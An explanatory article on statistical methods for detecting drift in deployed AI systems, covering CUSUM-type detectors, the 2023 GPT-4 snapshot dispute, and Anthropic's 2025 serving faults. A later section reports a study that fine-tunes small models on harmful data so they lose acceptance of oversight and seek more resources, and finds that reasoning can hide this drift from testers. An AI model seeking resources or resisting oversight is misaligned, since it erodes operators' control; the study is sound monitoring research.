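The theorem assumes that all results are independent, that those before the change follow one known distribution and those after it another, and that the change is abrupt and permanent. The constructed log meets all these assumptions, but a team watching a real agent usually knows only the approximate rate before the change.

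Which method is best also depends on the measure. The Shewhart chart, like the block rule, judges each new observation or batch alone. Xie and colleagues report that it is optimal for maximising the chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. They also call Lorden's measure pessimistic, because it assumes the worst possible run of results before the change. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) proposed averaging over those results and taking the worst case only over the time of the change. This measure is less pessimistic, but the best rule under it proved harder to find exactly. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) gives a solution for any finite run length, as an optimisation that a computer can approximate as closely as desired. It still requires the distributions before and after the change, and most teams don't know both.

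### Adding up the starting points instead of choosing one

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, named after work by Albert Shiryaev in the early 1960s and S. W. Roberts in 1966, uses the same likelihood ratios as CUSUM. Where CUSUM keeps only the best starting point, Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios from all of them:

R = (1 + previous R) × likelihood ratio

The ratio is 1.75 for a failure and 0.8125 for a success, and R starts at zero. After the ten results in the table, R is about 22. CUSUM's total of 1.26 is a logarithm, equivalent to a ratio of 3.5. R is larger because it also includes all the other starting points, which makes sense when nobody knows when the change happened.

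The procedure's false-alarm guarantee is easy to derive and much tighter than CUSUM's. As long as nothing changes, R grows by exactly one per task on average. If the alarm sounds when R reaches 1,000, the average number of tasks before a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000. For this log, the average is about 1,240, whereas CUSUM's equivalent guarantee was too low by a factor of 25. A team that can't run simulations can therefore still set a usable threshold.

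CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detect changes at similar speeds. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a comparison in which CUSUM had the shorter mean delay for changes soon after monitoring began, and Shiryaev–Roberts for later changes. The starting value of R also matters. Pollak had proposed drawing it at random, but *On optimality of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure for detecting a change in distribution* (2009) gives a counterexample in which a carefully chosen fixed value is strictly better. Tajer proves that, for one kind of pass/fail data, the best rule on Pollak's measure beats every version of Shiryaev–Roberts with a fixed starting value and a constant threshold.

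### When the old success rate is unknown

In machine learning, CUSUM is better known as the Page–Hinkley test. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, trace the two names to separate citation habits. Quality-control papers cite Page, and work on concept drift adds David Hinkley, who studied the method in 1971. The test accumulates deviations from a mean, less a small tolerance K. If x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, then after t tasks

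m(t) = sum of (x − mean − K) over tasks 1 to t

and the alarm sounds when m(t) exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold H. Subtracting the lowest value does the same job as resetting at zero. The usual choice of K is half the smallest shift worth detecting quickly.

With the mean fixed at the old failure rate of 0.20 and K at 0.075, a failure adds 0.725 and a success subtracts 0.275. Dividing CUSUM's scores by 0.767 gives +0.729 and −0.271, so the two detectors are practically the same. CUSUM's threshold of 6.9, divided by the same number, corresponds to an H of 9.0.

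The drift version adds a way to start without a baseline. Franck and colleagues found that papers on concept drift most often replace the fixed mean with the average of all results so far, including the latest. After a change, however, this average moves towards the new rate, so the deviations shrink. The table shows how much the total is expected to gain after task 200 in the log, and what would happen if the agent continued beyond task 400 at the same rate.

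| Tasks since the change | Expected gain, mean fixed at 0.20 | Expected gain, running mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 15.0 | 5.8 |
| 400 | 30.0 | 3.0 |

With a fixed mean, the expected gain reaches 9.0 after 120 tasks. With a running mean, it peaks at 5.8 and then declines, so an alarm at H = 9.0 would occur only by chance. The peak comes when the number of tasks since the change equals the number before it, and its height is proportional to that number. An expected gain of 9.0 would have required just over 300 good tasks before the change instead of 200. It is safer to estimate the mean from a good initial period and then hold it fixed, as quality engineers do.

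Franck and colleagues also find that the concept-drift literature pays little attention to how much the process varies. H can only be interpreted relative to that variation. A value that suits pass/fail results would produce constant false alarms on a score from 0 to 100, so a default copied from a software library may be far too strict or far too lax.

### When the size of the drop is unknown

The scores of +0.560 and −0.208 assume a fall to exactly 0.65. The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, lets the data supply the new rate. For every possible starting point, it takes the failure rate observed since then, call it q, and computes how much better q explains those n results than the old rate of 0.20 does:

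n × [q ln(q / 0.20) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / 0.80)]

The detector's statistic is the largest value over all starting points. A detector meant only for declines leaves out stretches where q is below 0.20.

If the rate has fallen only to 0.725, the expected number of failures in the last 100 tasks is 27.5. With that many failures, the GLR for those tasks is 1.6, while the CUSUM designed for 0.65 rises by only about 0.3. Lorden also proved that a suitably calibrated GLR detects a drop of any size asymptotically as fast as a CUSUM designed for that drop.

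At ordinary run lengths, this flexibility requires a higher threshold, because searching over many rates as well as many starting points creates more chances for a false alarm. Under Lorden's bound, a team that wants a guaranteed run length of 1,000 and cares only about falls to 0.725 or below must set the threshold at about 13.6 instead of 6.9. Bartroff and Tartakovsky say the bound is usually too pessimistic, so simulation would again give a lower value. The detector also has no one-line update, because the best-fitting rate differs for every starting point and the detector has to keep a record for each. Lorden and Pollak later proposed versions that need less computation and score each new result against a rate estimated from the results before it.

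ADWIN (adaptive windowing) requires the fewest assumptions. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007 for streams where neither the old rate nor the new one is known. It keeps a window of recent results, splits it at many points, and compares the means of the older and newer parts each time. If any difference is too large to attribute to chance, given the lengths of the two parts, it reports a change and drops the oldest results. The window grows while the agent is stable, which improves the baseline, and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length. In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, Tveten and Stakkeland (2025) considered ADWIN for monitoring ships' motors but decided that it offered too little control over the windows, because they wanted to ignore any change that lasted less than a day.

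### The split window as a special case

ADWIN resembles a comparison of halves but works as a sequential detector. All of these methods perform the same calculation and differ in which quantities they fix in advance.

Take the window from task 101 to task 300, with 80 successes in the older half and 65 in the newer. One explanation gives each half its own success rate, 0.80 and 0.65. The other gives both halves the common rate of 0.725. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them is

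[80 ln 0.80 + 20 ln 0.20 + 65 ln 0.65 + 35 ln 0.35] − [145 ln 0.725 + 55 ln 0.275] = 2.85

Twice this value is 5.70. The split-window z for the same counts is 2.375, and its square is 5.64. The two are close because, in large samples, twice the log-likelihood ratio is approximately z². The split-window statistic is therefore a likelihood-ratio test for a change at one chosen point.

A scan repeats the calculation for every possible split and keeps the largest value. It no longer depends on a lucky choice of split, but the limit of 1.96 no longer applies, which is why false alarms multiplied when Glazer moved the split to wherever the difference was largest. Tveten and Stakkeland use a statistic that, for each candidate change point, divides the sum of all deviations since then by the square root of their number, and they take the largest result. With a single candidate, this is an ordinary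 test of one window against a known baseline. They choose which candidates to include, and leave out recent ones so that brief faults don't count as drift.

| Detector | Rate before the change | Rate after the change | Change point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split window | estimated from the older half | estimated from the newer half | fixed in the middle |
| CUSUM | known | chosen in advance | best of all |
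| Shiryaev–Roberts | known | chosen in advance | sum over all |
| Page–Hinkley with a running mean | average of all results so far | set indirectly through K | best of all |
| GLR | known | estimated | best of all |
| ADWIN | estimated | estimated | tried at many points |

Each quantity that a detector has to estimate or search for makes it slower or more prone to false alarms than a detector given that quantity in advance. A team with 2,000 good results from a stable agent has little reason to let the detector estimate the old rate again, but a team that has just released a new agent must let the detector estimate it.

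### A wrong baseline

Suppose a team measures its agent on 100 tasks, counts 80 successes, and sets up CUSUM to detect a fall from 0.80 to 0.65, but the agent's true success rate is 0.75. An agent with that rate gets at least 80 successes on 100 tasks about 15% of the time. The unchanged agent's mean CUSUM score per task is then −0.016 instead of −0.054, so the running total tends to reach the threshold much sooner. With the threshold at 6.9, the average run length before a false alarm falls from about 25,000 tasks to about 1,000. With the calibrated threshold of 3.8, it falls from 1,000 to a little over 200.

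The opposite mistake delays real alarms. If the agent's true rate is 0.85 and it falls by the same 0.15, to 0.70, detection takes about 210 tasks on average with the higher threshold, instead of about 100. Tveten and Stakkeland call this blinding. Their detector compares a motor's temperature with a model's prediction, and maintenance on the cooling of some ships' motors left the readings about seven degrees below the prediction. An overheating motor would then have had to warm by about seven degrees before its reading exceeded the prediction.

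CUSUM is more vulnerable to this than a comparison of two halves because it treats the old rate as exact. As with a fixed reference window, the remedy is a longer baseline period.

### A smaller drop than the design

A CUSUM designed for a 65% success rate has a mean score of zero when the agent succeeds on 73% of its tasks. If the success rate declines but stays above 73%, the total still drifts downwards, so an alarm depends on chance. At a steady 74%, for example, the total falls by about 0.8 per week. With a CUSUM designed for 72.5%, the total would rise by about 1.0 per week at the same success rate.

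The table compares the two designs with both thresholds set to give an average run length of about 25,000. The second design's threshold is about 5.8.

| True rate after the change | Mean delay, designed for 0.65 | Mean delay, designed for 0.725 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | about 100 tasks | about 120 tasks |
| 0.725 | about 390 tasks | about 305 tasks |
| 0.74 | about 660 tasks | about 440 tasks |

Designing for the smaller drop delays detection of the large one by about 20 tasks, but shortens the delay for small ones by far more. It therefore seems sensible to design for the smallest decline that would justify action. At a run length of 1,000, the choice matters much less because chance contributes more to every alarm.

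### A slow decline

All the optimality results assume a sudden change. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish sudden change from gradual drift, in which old and new behaviour alternate for a while, and incremental drift, in which performance passes through intermediate levels. The steady decline from 0.80 to 0.60 over 2,000 tasks, which comparing adjacent halves of 100 almost never detected, is incremental drift.

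CUSUM does better because its baseline is fixed. Its mean score becomes positive at about task 700, when the success rate falls below 0.73, and after that each task adds slightly more on average than the one before. The expected total since that point reaches 6.9 roughly 420 tasks later, though random variation usually triggers the alarm sooner. A Page–Hinkley test with a running mean is much slower because the mean moves with the drift. The gap between the current failure rate and the running mean exceeds the tolerance of 0.075 only after task 1,500, and the expected gain does not reach 9.0 before the slide ends.

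### Results that arrive in groups

CUSUM adds up scores as if the results were independent, so correlated results raise its false alarm rate. The increase is larger than in a fixed comparison of two halves because CUSUM's average run length, the mean number of tasks before a false alarm, grows exponentially with the threshold, and the extra variance acts like a lower threshold. For the same groups of five, with a design effect of 1.8, and a threshold of 6.9, a rough calculation gives an average run length below 2,000 tasks instead of about 25,000.

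Multiplying the threshold by 1.8 approximately restores the run length but nearly doubles the delay. A team can also calibrate on the agent's own history by drawing whole groups at random from a good period and raising the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that in 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended the lower bound on the delay to dependent observations, provided that the evidence still accumulates at a steady average rate. But to compute the right scores, a team needs a model of how its results depend on one another, and few teams that monitor an agent are likely to have one.

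## Two dated snapshots compared: GPT-4 in 2023 and a calibrated test in 2026

CUSUM and related methods need a long run of results from one system. Outsiders who want to know whether an update changed a model usually have only two dated versions and one set of questions to put to both. This is the easiest form of split-window comparison, because the questions are identical and the change must lie between the two blocks of results. The best-known example still led to a dispute that had little to do with sampling noise.

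Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered both versions of each model through its API, so the researchers could give them the same prompts. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to a low 0.1. These are the main results for GPT-4:

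| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a digit puzzle (500 questions) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| Answering an opinion survey at all (1,506 questions) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answering sensitive questions it should refuse (100 questions) | 21% | 5% |
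| Answering multi-step questions as a Wikipedia-searching agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Both models also gained about two points on visual puzzles. GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction to GPT-4. On prime numbers, for example, it rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Chance can't explain the largest of these changes. GPT-4's fall in accuracy on prime numbers has a z of about 16 by the formula for two halves of a log. For smaller changes, it helps to know how often one version's answers change between runs. Chen and colleagues measured this only for GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey, which they gave twice to each version. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers between runs and the June version changed 7.0%, whereas 27% of answers differed between March and June.

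They report no such repeat for GPT-4, or for any task with right and wrong answers. On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed between versions, but its accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, so the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones. Without a repeat run, we can't tell how many of those answers would have changed by chance even if GPT-4 had stayed the same.

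### A changed answer or a lost ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied in July 2023, in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do under some prompt) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). They argued that models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that developers never repeat for the largest models. Fine-tuning is cheap, happens regularly and mostly changes behaviour, so we should expect behaviour to drift while capability stays roughly the same. This expectation rests on how companies generally built models in 2023, not on measurements of GPT-4, but Narayanan and Kapoor supported it with two specific objections.

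The first version of the study covered four tasks and found a decline on two, code and prime numbers. For code, it checked only whether a reply ran exactly as delivered. The June GPT-4 had started to put the formatting marks that chat windows use to display code around its programs. A reply with those marks doesn't run, so the test counted every such reply as a failure, whether or not the code inside was correct.

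The prime-number test was also flawed because all 500 numbers in it were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have had a perfect score. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In their view, all four versions were equally bad at the task. The models listed the divisors to check in their written reasoning but gave an answer without dividing by any of them.

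Chen and colleagues' final version of the study, from October 2023, adds 500 composites to the 500 primes and cites the reply. Its figures confirm that the June GPT-4 called nearly every number composite (about 99% of them). Answering this way scores about 2% on primes alone, nearly 100% on composites alone and 51% on the even mix, so how bad the drift looks depends on which numbers are tested.

The revision also rescored the code after removing the extra text. On this scoring, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% to 70% between the two snapshots. With only 50 problems, the z for this gain is about 1.8, just below the usual threshold for significance, so the result is a possible improvement rather than the collapse that first appeared.

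In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers still fell, from 84% to 51%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that the March version was only guessing, because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30 so that no shortcut would work. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test. The March GPT-4 may not have used this rule, since Chen and colleagues read its reasoning on eight numbers and found it mostly sound. But its score could have come from either testing for primes or looking at the last digit.

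The revised paper makes a more telling comparison between the researchers' usual prompt, which told the models to think step by step, and one that asked for the answer alone.

| GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, asked to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes, asked for the answer only | 59.6% | 50.5% |
| Happy numbers, asked to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, asked for the answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |

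The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply on prime numbers fell from 638 characters to 4. Its scores are therefore best compared with the March version's scores when that version also answered directly. On that comparison, the June version was slightly better at happy numbers and nine points worse at primes. Most of the lost accuracy had come from written steps that an update had stopped the model from producing.

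In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they saw no evidence that GPT-4's capability had degraded, though slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out. Showing a loss of capability would require finding the best prompt for each version and comparing the two best scores, which neither study did. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

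For someone whose software ran GPT-4's code directly, four in five of the programs that used to run no longer did. Narayanan and Kapoor note that changed behaviour can hurt users as much as lost capability. Capability drift in a deployed system includes both, because either one lowers the system's success rate. The right repair still depends on the cause. A line of code that strips the formatting marks would have restored the success rate, whereas a real loss of programming ability would have meant changing models.

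Format can also produce false gains, and may explain part of GPT-4's rise from 1.2% to 37.8% as a search agent. In one example that Chen and colleagues examine, the March version had found the right answer but hadn't written it in the form the agent software expected, so the software returned an error.

### The same comparison two years later

The GPT-4 study compared two fixed versions that OpenAI had labelled. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-5's behaviour had reversed under an unchanged API name, with no labelled versions to compare. The paper studied how chatbots respond to users who slide into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. A second model played the user over 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back.

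The earlier results came from a mid-August 2025 run of SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, which showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In early October, the ratio on the same 14 opening prompts was roughly the reverse.

Two separate runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a changed test script. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the older ChatGPT-4o served as a control and scored about the same in both runs. That makes a fault in the set-up less likely, though 14 conversations is a small sample and nobody ran the August version twice. Results also depended on the interface. In October, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window that most people use.

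### Calibrating the comparison before using it

None of these studies reports how small a change it could have detected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a way to estimate this for a related problem, whether running a model more cheaply makes its answers worse. The method begins with a null test, in which the unmodified model answers the same prompts twice and a judge scores both sets of answers. Both sets come from the same distribution, so the true average difference between their scores is zero, however biased the judge may be. Any difference that appears is noise, and the spread of that noise shows how much to expect in a real comparison.

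Over 220 prompts, Kaplan measured a difference of −0.05 on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. Individual results were much less stable. The unmodified model repeated its own outcome, right or wrong, on only 31 of 40 hard math and programming tasks with checkable answers. The temperature was 0.7, so GPT-4 at 0.1 would probably have varied less, but the 2023 study had no such repeatability figure for its medical exam.

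Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, from October 2026, applies the method to changes over time. It measures dispositions (stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests) rather than capabilities. The same statistics apply to both because each answer counts as aligned (behaving as intended) or not, just as each task counts as a success or a failure.

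The questions come in three sets. The first, which Kaplan calls self-interest, tests whether the model declines chances to gain more resources or influence than its task needs. The second tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and the third consists of plainly harmful requests. Kaplan tested two open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot.

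Forty versions and settings, including the fine-tuned copies, answered the self-interest questions twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

A null test only shows that the method raises no alarm when nothing has changed. To test whether it detects real drift, Kaplan produced drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers, which he calls the dose, ranged from none to all of the set. The reference is a copy of the model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning itself has side effects. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 19 points after training on correct medical advice alone, and a comparison with the original model would have wrongly attributed that drop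 to the harmful advice too.

Each self-interest question came in six paraphrases with correlated answers, so Kaplan calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. In some comparisons, this tripled the estimated variance. The correlation also means that an evaluation with eight questions has only eight independent units, even with thousands of replies.

The smallest detectable drift is 2.8 standard errors, by the same power calculation that set the length of each half of the log. Across several comparisons that found little or no drift, it was, in percentage points:

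| | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5 to 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 11 to 15 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5 to 8.0 | 8.6 to 8.7 | 22 to 23 |
| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 | 7.6 to 11.3 | 20 to 21 |

The first two columns use 30 questions each, and the last uses 35 without paraphrases. The test is most sensitive for Qwen with reasoning on because it gives the aligned answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, and success rates close to 100% vary little. However, such a high rate leaves almost no room to show an improvement. Detecting a drift of 5 points on the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions.

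When the judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. Its inconsistency made up 2% to 16% of the variance in the self-interest comparisons, while the models' own randomness made up 73% to 96%. On these figures, a better judge would hardly help, and extra questions would improve precision far more. This covers only how often one judge disagrees with itself, not what happens if the judge changes between the two dates.

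When a comparison detects no drift, Kaplan reports an upper bound on how large the drift could still be. The bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. For instance, with reasoning on, Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers differed from the reference by −1.2 points on self-interest, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. With reasoning off, training on 25% harmful answers gave a difference of −4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. A conventional test would find no significant change in either case, but the second result is compatible with a drift of up to 9.2 points.

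The 2023 study provides only weak evidence that GPT-3.5's coding performance was stable. With the extra text removed, its success rate was 46% in March and 48% in June, but the same calculation gives a bound of about 18 points if the two sets of 50 results are treated as independent.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning made GPT-4 look better in March 2023 than in June. Kaplan found that reasoning can also hide a change. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the share of aligned answers on self-interest moved from the reference. Each Qwen row gives results for one set of weights under two settings.

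| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

A tester who left reasoning on would have passed the 75% model. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points less aligned. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, versus 2% with reasoning on.

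A short stretch of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, although the model usually hadn't finished when Kaplan cut it off. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a stock sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but that result is much less certain.

A ceiling effect is part of the explanation. Reasoning raised the reference model's aligned answers from 84% to 97%, and differences are harder to see when every version scores near the top. But a ceiling effect can't hide a 30-point difference. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also allow the model's original safety training to take effect again. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

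The model also doesn't appear to reason its way to a bad answer and then conceal it. At the 75% dose, its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, and under 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

Every drift test should therefore record the reasoning setting. If the setting changes between two dates, scores can move even though the weights are the same. Leaving reasoning on for both tests can also hide a change in the weights. Operators sometimes adjust the setting, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026. For a model that allows both, testing with and without reasoning roughly doubles the cost but seems well worth it.

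How far these results generalize is uncertain. Both models are small, with eight or nine billion weights, and Kaplan induced the drift on purpose, with only one training run for most doses. He did not test any closed models or provider updates. Readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about three points between server instances, and some comparisons with reasoning turned on used different instances. A three-point drift in those comparisons might come from the server, even though it is statistically detectable.

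Kaplan also chose self-interest and oversight after they moved most in a preliminary run. He wrote new questions for the main experiments, so the effects reported here don't come from the data that suggested them. In the preliminary run, the average over seven dispositions showed no detectable change, while self-interest fell by about 18 points. An overall score can hide drift in one disposition, just as an average success rate hides a fault that affects few requests.

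To apply the method to a provider's updates, a tester has to run the old version twice for the null test while it is still available. Providers eventually retire even dated versions, and under a name like the one Kirgis and colleagues tested, the old version can disappear without notice. A team that may later want to prove a change therefore has to run its probe tasks twice on every test date.

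## Claude in August and September 2025: faults that affected only some requests

Comparing two dated versions works if everyone who requests a version gets the same system. In late summer 2025, that was not true of Anthropic's Claude models. Two people could send the same question to the same version, and one might reach a working server while the other reached a faulty one.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of complaints to three faults in the company's serving software. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Each fault affected only some requests.

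| Fault | Began | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | new routing from September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | rollback by September 2 |
| Faulty choice of tokens | August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | rollbacks on September 4 and 12 |

### What Anthropic reports

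In the first fault, routing software mistakenly sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error began on August 5 and affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to these servers. The misrouted share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. It peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

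About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too.

The second fault, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English could find Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

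The third fault was in the fast approximate search that Anthropic used to find the most probable candidates for each token. With certain configurations, the search returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024, written for a different symptom, hid the problem until engineers removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause of that symptom. This fault was harder to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

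Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change.

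### How a small share hides a large fault

The postmortem gives no figure for how much worse the affected answers were, so this example assumes that success on misrouted requests fell from 0.8 to 0.4. If Anthropic had sent a 500-question benchmark through the ordinary routing in mid-August, about four questions would have gone to the wrong servers. That would have lowered the expected score by 1.6 correct answers, compared with a standard error of about nine. A benchmark run on dedicated test servers would not have been affected.

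The average falls by 0.4 times the share of requests affected. The table uses the sample-size formula for comparing two halves of a log, again with 80% power.

| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average | Results needed in each window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 0.00072 | about 4.8 million |
| 0.8% | 0.0032 | about 246,000 |
| 16% | 0.064 | about 680 |
| 100% | 0.4 | about 20 |

(Using the old rate's variance for both windows gives 245,000 and 610 for the middle rows.)

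A large provider handles enough requests to fill such windows, but people or software must grade each one, and even then a fall of 0.0032 would be hard to interpret. If a system succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, a drop of 0.8 percentage points in the share of easy tasks produces the same fall.

Sticky routing further weakens the pooled comparison because failures cluster within sessions. If each session has 20 tasks that all go to the same kind of server, the comparison at a 16% share needs about 1,460 results per window instead of 680.

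### Splitting the traffic

If the log records each request's length and server pool, an analyst can compare short requests on the long-context servers with short requests elsewhere, and 20 of each are enough. At a 0.8% share, 20 of every 2,500 requests are misrouted. Since both groups come from the same days, a change in what users ask for affects them about equally, as long as the router doesn't send harder tasks to one pool.

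An outsider can't see the server labels but can compare platforms. Vertex AI had almost no misrouted requests, so an outsider who sent the same probe tasks there and to Anthropic's own API could have used the Vertex AI results as a nearly clean control.

Nobody knows beforehand which label will matter, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. In the next table, the assumed fault affects 0.8% of all traffic and lies entirely within one of several equal-sized groups. The corrected limit keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round of comparisons at 5%.

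| Groups | Share affected in the faulty group | Chance of a false alarm with the limit at 1.96 | Corrected limit | Results needed in the faulty group | Results needed in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 5% | 1.96 | 246,000 | 246,000 |
| 10 | 8% | 40% | 2.81 | 4,400 | 44,000 |
| 100 | 80% | 99% | 3.48 | 75 | 7,500 |

Even after the correction, splitting helps a lot when the label fits the fault, but it makes the fault harder to detect when the label doesn't fit. If the same fault were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would need about 418,000 results per window, or 4.2 million in all. It therefore makes sense to keep the pooled monitor running alongside the split ones.

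Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, list multiple comparisons among the three main challenges of monitoring many streams with sequential detectors. If each of 100 groups has its own CUSUM with an average run length of 1,000 results, the first false alarm in any group comes after about ten results per group. Raising that figure back to 1,000 requires a run length of about 100,000 for each monitor, which increases the threshold by ln 100, or 4.6, from 6.9 to 11.5. In the group where 80% of requests are faulty, success falls from 0.80 to 0.48. By Lorden's formula, monitoring 100 groups instead of one increases the delay in detecting that fall from 27 results to 46.

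A team also has to decide which kind of error to limit. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) points out that a guaranteed run length for each stream does not limit the errors in the combined list of alarms. The team can cap the chance that the list contains any false alarm, the expected number of false alarms, or their expected proportion (the false discovery rate). If an engineer can check a flagged server group in a few minutes, capping the false discovery rate is probably enough. An automatic rule that takes servers out of service needs a stricter limit.

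Splitting results by user helps because sticky routing concentrates a bad server's failures among the users sent to it. A user whose 20 tasks all go to a bad server can expect 8 successes instead of 16. If the true success rate is 0.80, a session with 8 or fewer successes occurs about once in 10,000. But about 100 of every million healthy sessions would be that poor, so one user's poor session is weak evidence of a fault unless other users on the same server had one too.

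### Faults that leave a mark

Dilution matters much less when a fault produces something that normal replies almost never contain. If 0.8% of English replies contained stray Thai characters, a tester would need about 375 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, but these would not detect a reply that is merely less intelligent.

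*API-TAIL* (2026) applies a similar idea to sellers who secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. It scores each reply by how unlikely the advertised model would be to produce it, then counts the extreme scores instead of averaging them all. The experiments mixed real replies from substitute models into text from the advertised one. With 200 short replies, the method detected an older release of the same model 73% of the time when it supplied a quarter of the replies, 33% when it supplied a tenth, and 9% when it supplied a twentieth. It detected a model from a different family 76% of the time even when that model supplied only a twentieth. Counting extreme scores therefore helps mainly when the advertised model would be very unlikely to produce the faulty replies. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so an outsider could not have used it on Claude.

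### User reports

Users noticed the faults before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. The first reports came in early August, but the company could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credited detailed community reports with helping to isolate the first two faults the company announced, on September 9. Reports about Opus 3 then led the company to roll back the token-selection code for that model as well.

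Complaints alone are a poor measure, though. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Simon Willison found one of Anthropic's early notices remarkable because complaints about worsening models often turn out to be unfounded.

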